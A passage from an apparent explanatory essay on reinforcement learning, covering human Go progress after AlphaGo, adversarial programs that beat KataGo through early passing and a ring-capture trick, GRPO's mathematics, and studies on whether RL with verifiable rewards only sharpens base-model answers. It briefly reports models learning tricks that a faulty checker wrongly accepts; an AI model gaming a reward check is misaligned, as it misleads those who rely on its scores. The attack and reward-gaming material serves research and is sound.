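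Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position new to both players. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and grading by KataGo may slightly overstate players' progress because they practise with similar programs. Still, the timing of the improvement, after 66 flat years, strongly suggests that the programs contributed to it. They had produced knowledge that professionals lacked, and professionals could learn at least part of it.

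### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo also learned by self-play with search, and it is far stronger than any person in normal games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

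The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulated positions per move, more than enough to be superhuman, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of games. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move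 on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

Amateurs beat both attackers easily, so neither was a good Go player. But people could learn to win the same way. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone.

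Real self-play covers only the positions that its own games reach, so it lacks the guarantee of an idealised form, which in theory ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A plan that any amateur can beat soon disappears from games between strong copies of a program, so KataGo's training games probably contained too few of these rings for it to learn how to judge them. A program trained by imitation has a similar problem when a mistake takes it into a situation that its demonstrators never showed, and self-play does not remove that problem.

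KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the ring. Its win rate fell to 17.5% when KataGo searched 100,000 positions. Training on ring positions had made KataGo harder to attack but had not taught it a general understanding of rings. The researchers think that much more of this training might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

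KataGo's strength in ordinary play is real despite these defeats. The attacker could practise indefinitely against an opponent that never learned from its losses, whereas a professional who lost to the same trick twice would probably stop falling for it. But the defeats show that "superhuman" describes a program's results against the opponents it usually meets. KataGo could beat every professional without understanding everything that a competent amateur understands.

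### What games supply

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the knowledge they built in. The search needs the rules to work out the position after every move it considers. A shop manager thinking of raising the price of bread has no such rules for how customers will respond, so a search through 1,600 imagined responses would be only as good as the manager's guesses.

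Games can also be restarted immediately and without harm, so AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of times as it learned. A medical team cannot restore a patient to their original condition 1,600 times to try different treatments. Even when a robot can safely drop cups while learning, each attempt takes as long as the physical movement does.

The rules of a board game can also determine who won. Human scoring conventions in Go leave the result unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so DeepMind trained with a stricter scoring rule that gave every finished game a definite result. Nobody had to judge whether the play was good. DeepMind later found equally definite checks outside board games, such as in AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, and in AlphaProof. But no rule determines which of two essays is better or whether a business plan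 was wise.

Self-play also gives the learner an opponent at its own level. Two random players are evenly matched, so even the first games produce both wins and losses, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. Wang and colleagues lost this advantage when they trained an attacker against KataGo. The attacker started with random parameters and would have lost nearly every game against the finished program, so they began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They could do this because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history. An unsolved problem in mathematics doesn't come with easier versions, and a beginner who attempts it a million times will most likely fail every time, so the results won't show which attempts were better.

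## How a reward changes a language model

Training software turns the scores of a language model's attempts at a problem into changes to the network's parameters. A common procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so if they all fail, even a million attempts can leave the model unchanged.

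### One update

In the earlier example of adding the primes below 20, three of the eight rollouts earned a reward of 1 and five earned 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.375, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread that comes to about 0.48 here:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. Researchers call the result, $\hat A_i$, the advantage. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The software then makes every token in the successful attempts a little more likely and every token in the failures a little less likely. In full, it gives each token a value, averages the values over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group, and adjusts the parameters to increase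 the result. The value of the $t$-th token of attempt $i$ is

$$\min\big[w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the attempt. The term $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

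Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a success gives no further credit once $w_{i,t}$ passes 1.2. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. At that rate, the rare token needs 22 rounds of fresh attempts to reach 0.5, and it must appear in successful attempts in every round. The team raised the upper limit to 1.28, which cuts this to 16 rounds.

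Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the correct steps in an attempt that went wrong later. Useful steps gain only on average, over many attempts. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when the average favours the right step. For each step they take the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{step taken})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{step not taken})}$$

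The expected update makes a step more likely if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that don't, and less likely if they succeed less often. Suppose that attempts which leave 1 off the list of primes reach the correct answer, 77, in 60% of cases, while the others reach it in 5%, by a lucky slip. RL then trains the model to leave out 1. But suppose a weak model makes so many mistakes with a careful method that it succeeds 2% of the time, while a crude guess succeeds 5% of the time. RL then makes the careful method less likely, although it would have been the better method once the model could carry it out. Barzilai and colleagues prove that failures of this kind can happen in a simplified setting, where RL chooses among fixed skills and learns only from successes.

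Dividing by the spread gives more weight to rare successes. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a bias because it favours problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The bias is probably useful when a model has just solved something for the first time. Averaging over each attempt's length is less helpful, because it penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. *OR Else* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that corrects a bias towards longer responses.

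### Groups without a signal

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. (The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive the consequence. If $g_i$ is the change to the parameters that would make attempt $i$ more likely, the rewards push the parameters in the direction

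$$\hat A_1g_1+\hat A_2g_2+\cdots+\hat A_Gg_G$$

With every advantage at zero, the sum is zero and there is no push. Eight successes out of eight have the same result.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
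| 1 in 2 | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.0064% |

With groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts learns something on about 0.8% of its visits to the problem. On average it needs about 125 visits, or 1,000 attempts, to get its first success. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which raise the share of useful visits to 6.2%, but each visit takes eight times as many attempts, so the model still needs about 1,000 attempts to get its first success.

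The *DAPO* software discards groups without a signal and samples other problems until the batch is full. This step raised the trained model's accuracy from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. But the model still learns nothing from a problem whose attempts all failed. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the hardest problems are nearly always discarded, so the model trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty. It proposes giving hard problems more attempts. Cai and colleagues instead supply a few worked solutions from a stronger model, which reintroduces imitation.

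*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) directly tested how much the starting point matters by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Success depended strongly on how likely a model was to produce the quotation before RL, and models with no real chance of producing it did not learn it.

### The best result under a penalty

Now suppose that attempts cost nothing, so that training can find the best possible policy for a single problem. Let $q(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $R(y)$ the reward. With a penalty for drifting, RL maximizes

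$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Next, define a new policy by multiplying each base probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

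$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

When the reward is 0 or 1, every correct answer gains by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before the rescaling. Take a base model that succeeds 1% of the time, and let $1/\beta$ be 5. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, the new success rate is

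$$\frac{0.01\times 148.4}{0.99+0.01\times 148.4}\approx 0.60$$

A base success rate of 0.1% would rise to about 13%.

The best policy keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same as in the base model. If one correct method accounted for 0.9% of the base model's attempts and another for 0.1%, they end up at about 54% and 6% after training. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the trained model becomes the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. For a single problem, sampling this ideal model once is equivalent to sampling the base model until an answer passes the check, so RL adds no answers that repeated sampling and checking couldn't find.

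Actual training reinforces methods less evenly, because it reinforces only what it samples. In 1,000 attempts the common method would succeed about nine times and the rare one about once, and a short run may miss the rare one. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that rewards and penalties both push probability towards the token that is already most likely. The model samples that token most often, so that token gets the most rewards. When a penalty lowers the probability of a less likely token, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely one.

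The penalty usually leaves room for training to make rare answers common. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04, which makes the factor $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. By the formula, even a success rate of one in a million would become near certainty. This comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens. *DAPO* dropped the penalty completely, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The obstacle is that the model has to find a rare answer before training can multiply its probability. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes this precise for training on a stored set of attempts. If the set lacks some of the ideal policy's answers, further training on it cannot recover what those answers would have been worth.

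### The argument that RL cannot leave the base model

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is limited because a reward multiplies an answer's probability, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. In the paper, a model's support is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. The paper's theorem states that RL which learns only from the model's own attempts cannot add an answer to the support, because the model never writes that answer and so no reward can make it more likely. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model cannot solve a problem that the base model would never solve.

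The theorem is correct but, read literally, does not apply to today's language models, because the last stage of the network, the softmax, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses the same fact to prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on how far a model's writing can drift from human language, whereas imitating a fixed collection of texts does. The proof does not show that such drift will happen, but it does mean that starting from human text is not in itself a limit.

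Wu and colleagues therefore move to a practical version, in which an answer counts as out of reach if its probability is below a threshold such as one in 10,000. For an update without deliberate exploration, they bound the new probability of such an answer by

$$e^{1/\beta}\left(\tau+\sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\delta$ limits the model's drift so far, measured by the KL divergence. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.0001, $1/\beta$ is 5 and the model has drifted by only 0.01. The bound comes to 21, and since no probability exceeds 1, it rules out nothing. Even if the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ were as small as 1, the bound would be 14%. Going from a 1% success rate to 60%, as in the example above, takes a drift of about 2.1. The bound therefore confines only a model that has hardly changed.

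A threshold for single texts is also the wrong test, because training depends on the combined probability of all the texts that pass the check. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10<sup>−46</sup>. By this standard, every long solution is out of reach, even an ordinary one. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) similarly distinguishes covering a correct answer from covering a particular line of reasoning that leads to it, and notes that the first is a weaker requirement.

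Wu and colleagues soften the theory in a revised version, changing "May Not" in the subtitle "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "May or May Not". They first stated that any RLVR update reduces the variety of a model's outputs, but now give a counterexample in which a model moves from 10% right and 90% wrong to an even split, which is more varied. They also show that the ideal update can never lower pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, and that it can make rare solutions likely enough to find in practice. If RL lowers pass@k in experiments, the cause must therefore be something the ideal formula leaves out.

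The revised paper also calculates that after 8,192 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level. A long training run might well find a solution that common by chance.

### What exploration costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how many attempts a learner needs. Their answer depends on the coverage coefficient,

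$$C=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

which is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any answer's probability above the base model's. In the example with a 1% success rate it is 60. Roughly, $C$ is the number of attempts the base model needs before a good answer turns up by chance. For a worst case they prove that a learner needs a number of samples at least in proportion to the smaller of $C$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, unless it tries out a large share of all possible answers.

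In the proof, a single problem has a single good answer, which the learner has to find. It can search through parameter settings until one makes the answer likely, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Its only alternative is to keep sampling the base model until the answer appears.

Good coverage reduces the computation a learner needs, but it isn't necessary for learning from few scores. An algorithm that deliberately seeks unfamiliar answers can learn from fairly few scores even when coverage is poor, though nobody knows how to run one quickly. Foster and colleagues propose a compromise called SpannerSampling. It draws many answers from the base model and, in its first phase, gets scores only for pairs of answers that differ enough from the pairs already scored. This keeps the number of scores modest, although the number of samples still grows with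 $C$. It would help most when checking takes a lot of effort, for example when a person has to read every answer.

These results apply to a simplified model in which training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features, much like retraining only the last layer of a network. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The amount of training needed stays manageable when the base model has a reasonable chance of a correct answer, but it may grow exponentially when the model does no better than random guessing, just as each extra digit in a password multiplies the work of guessing it by ten. Both papers describe worst cases, and real problems usually offer more clues than a password.

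A learner needs far fewer attempts if it can explore one step at a time. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 10<sup>10</sup> tries. But if the learner can return to a partial solution and check whether its latest step was right, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Foster and colleagues prove a similar reduction under extra assumptions. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that learners that must start from the beginning each time are limited by what the model can reach in its own complete attempts, but that this limit doesn't apply to every learner. AlphaGo Zero's search could try many continuations from one position, whereas standard GRPO starts every attempt from the question and scores only the end. *Representation-Based Exploration for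 Language Models* (2025) calls for deliberately rewarding novel and diverse attempts, because ordinary sampling may not realize RL's full potential.

### Learning on one problem changes the odds on others

The formula for the best policy treats each problem as if it had its own table of probabilities. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so a success on one changes the probabilities for others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured this by comparing a shared network with a policy that had separate parameters for each problem. Training on one problem clearly affected the others in the shared network, but had exactly zero effect on them when the parameters were separate.

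Suppose a hard problem needs three steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. With $1/\beta$ at 5, training on this problem alone would raise the success rate to at most 13%. But the training set might also contain easier problems that each need only one of the steps. The model solves these 10% of the time, so a group of eight attempts gives a signal 57% of the time. If training on them raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the success rate on the hard problem becomes about 51%, even though the model never trained on it. Experiments on curricula and on combining skills test whether language models build on easier problems in this way.

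Sharing also lets a model learn from rarer successes. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will solve about eight of the problems. One success is far too few to learn from on any single problem, but if all eight solutions use the same new idea, training can reinforce that idea eight times. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* found an effect like this in a small artificial world, where successes under any of the world's rules strengthened one shared mechanism. Whether RL discovered a new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts, over the whole run, that contained a success using it. The model kept its old habits unless that number passed a threshold, after which it adopted the action and used it under other rules too. A curve fitted to the results predicted outcomes for training settings between those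 tested, but not for new model sizes.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) tested whether training language models on one type of question about probabilities in networks of cause and effect improves their answers to other types. In models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, RL improved those answers more than supervised fine-tuning did, but only for some combinations of model size and training questions. The models that improved made fewer errors in intermediate calculations, which many of the questions share. Models that were not competent enough before RL did not benefit.

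Because problems share parameters, rewarding a wrong answer to one can also encourage wrong answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* examined wrong answers that a faulty check accepted. It used a score on which 1 means that two problems push the parameters in the same direction and 0 means that their pushes are unrelated. When the fault was most uniform across problems, the average score was 0.29 for wrong answers and only 0.03 for correct ones. In that experiment, a common trick transferred much more easily than the right answers did, probably because each problem had a different right answer.

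Even with a perfect check, RL can make a model better at most problems but worse at a few. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models RL as choosing among strategies that many problems share. Suppose one strategy solves 90 out of 100 problems and another solves the remaining ten, and the base model uses the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. RL favours the first strategy because it earns more reward on average. If its share rises to 99%, the average success rate rises from 66% to 89%, but the ten problems that used to take about three attempts each now take about 100.

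## Evidence that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing answers more likely

If RL only makes a model's existing answers more frequent, the base model should be able to solve everything the trained model solves, given enough attempts and a way to check the results. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in April 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models caught up and usually solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

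Later studies found that a few changed words account for most of the gain in some models, and that even random rewards can raise some scores. Together they are good evidence that short RL runs on small models mostly make existing answers more likely. But lucky guesses and leaked test questions distort several of the measurements, and the studies used much less training than the leading companies do.

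### Measuring what a model can solve at all

An ordinary test score, pass@1, doesn't separate how many problems a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. Suppose a trained model solves 60 out of 100 problems every time and never solves the other 40, while its base model solves each of the 100 in 5% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. At 18 attempts the base model overtakes the trained model, and at 128 it solves nearly all the problems.

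Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, shows this difference. Making exactly $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy figure, so researchers make a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ would all be wrong. If two out of 128 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@16 is 23.5% and pass@128 is 100%.

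Yue and colleagues chose pass@128 because they wanted to find the limit of what a model could produce, and a majority vote would have discarded correct answers that came up only once or twice. A high pass@128 is still of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 128 answers is right.

### The crossing curves

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. The base models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The study also tested two RL-trained models known for strong results on the AIME competition, including the 32-billion-parameter model from the *DAPO* project. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. Yue and colleagues made similar comparisons on programming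 problems and on geometry problems with pictures, using starting models that had already had some fine-tuning.

On all the mathematical benchmarks, the base models overtook their trained versions as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the two especially strong trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind eventually. The same pattern appeared on programming and visual problems.

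Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to see how the gap develops. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level math problems, and kept 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
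| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, the whole run went through the training set about 29 times, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

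The loss of coverage was also small early in training. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms in short runs, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. Coverage shrank clearly only with longer training.

Trained models lose coverage partly because their answers are less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also helped a little but did not close the gap.

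### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Average curves could hide cases where RL gains some problems and loses others, so Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a subset of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Across both sets, RL gained one problem and lost eight.

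They also asked whether the trained model's solutions would be surprising coming from the base model. The measure is perplexity,

$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th of them after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and less predictable text scores higher. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities like those of the base model's most typical ones.

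This test is weaker than it looks, partly because it covers only two problems. It also relies on perplexity, which averages over tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens barely affect it. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, although the whole text becomes about 10<sup>19</sup> times less likely.

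Through distillation, DeepSeek had trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This copy scored well above the base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect new abilities when a model acquires them. The copy learned solutions the base model could not find alone, but DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale RL, and the comparison doesn't show how much of DeepSeek-R1's ability came from that training.

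Yue and colleagues think language differs from Go because it allows far more possible sequences. In their view, attempts that stray from what the model learned in pretraining mostly turn into nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar methods.

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once. At large $k$, a correct final number is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve the problem.

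Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are right. They compared the 32-billion-parameter *DAPO* model with its base model, allowing each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up, as before, when only final answers counted, but the trained model kept a clear lead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when the reasoning also had to be right. The base model could not have memorised the AIME 2025 problems, because they appeared after its training data had been collected.

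The two models differed little, however, on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 benchmarks, where the base model quickly found properly reasoned solutions. RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics problems and freer answer formats.

People cannot read that many solutions, so Wen and colleagues had a language model with 8 billion parameters assess each one several times, and checked some of its assessments by hand. That model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may favour the explicit style that RL tends to produce and mark down a base model's terse but sound solution. This would exaggerate the RL-trained model's lead.

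Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. On grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

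These counts are too small to settle the dispute over AIME. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where luck is a much less likely explanation because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident. Wen and colleagues give a good reason to distrust AIME scores at 1,024 attempts, and some evidence that RL extended what one 32-billion-parameter model could properly solve within that many attempts, but they do not overturn the general pattern.

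### Sampling more cleverly instead of training

If RL only makes a base model's likely answers even more likely, a better way of sampling might achieve the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and samples from the resulting distribution. The method needs no verifier or training problems.

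Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts 40% of its solutions with "Factor" and always continues those in the same way. It starts the other 60% with "Try" and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each of these two solutions has a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model would start with "Try" 84% of the time, because that is the more common first word. Power sampling would start with "Factor" 61% of the time, because that leads to the most likely solution.

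Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible solutions, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program writes part of a solution, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then decides which version to keep, mainly by comparing the probabilities that the model gives them. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. (*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 out of 16 comparisons.)

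On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after RL. On programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the RL version 53.7%, though the RL had used only mathematics. In a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling did far better than RL at programming, but that RL run had barely improved the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

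Lowering the temperature alone thus accounted for two thirds of the RL gain on MATH-500. This helps explain why *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported smaller gains from power sampling. Its baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. Compared with that baseline, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, about 18% of the gain from RL.

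Power sampling failed on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that on AIME 2024 and 2025 it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token, while RL scored roughly 6 to 10 points higher. Part of the failure may come from the sampler itself, since more of its long solutions got stuck in repetition or ended without an answer. A more basic reason is that power sampling favours solutions to which the base model gives high probability, whereas RL favours solutions that pass the check. On easy problems these are mostly the same. When the most likely solution is wrong, power sampling makes the error more consistent, as a majority vote does when most voters are mistaken.

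RL may well make existing answers more likely, but on hard problems it does not only favour those that were already most likely.

### The few words that matter

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in a solution RL makes the difference. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, on which RL had raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. In their main experiment, the base model and the trained model received the same unfinished solution at every step. If they ranked the same next token as most likely, the software sampled the next token from the base model. Otherwise, it used the trained model's top-ranked token.

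The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model (95% interval 77% to 109%). Those few tokens changed the rest of each solution. Solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens for the base model alone, about 6,200 for the combination and about 6,500 for the trained model.

The first borrowed word was always "Alright". When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest without help, it scored 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The word probably cues the careful, self-checking style of text that follows it in the training data.

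The later choices contributed more, and nobody has reduced them to a simple rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work. In one successful solution, it wrote "Wait" after adding up a total, then checked whether it had counted anything twice. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions at fixed kinds of places, the score fell to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words that, for example, phrased a step differently.

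Each borrowed token was, by definition, different from the base model's most likely token at that position. Using the base model's most likely token there instead gave only 14.7%. RL had therefore taught the model which token to choose at particular points, and had not just made it choose its most likely token more often. The result is still compatible with sharpening in the broad sense, because the base model might sometimes choose the borrowed token by itself.

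The combination also had the highest coverage, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly isn't. Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not establish that RL created new lines of reasoning. The result does suggest that a trained model's coverage at large $k$ understates the value of what it learned, because its choices solved more problems when the base model's varied output supplied the rest.

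### Inside a trained network

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how RL changes a model's internal activity. They used a single sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into recurring patterns called features, many of which a person can name. They trained it on activity from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at many stages of RL, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

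Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly near the end of the network. Those that grew stronger responded to features of the text such as arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the base model, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% it reached through RL. But an answer counted only if it was both correct and in the required format. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored the format, so this short RL run had mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly.

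They next took 29 grade-school problems that a related base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so they were not hard for it. The result is a clear example of sharpening, but it provides little evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

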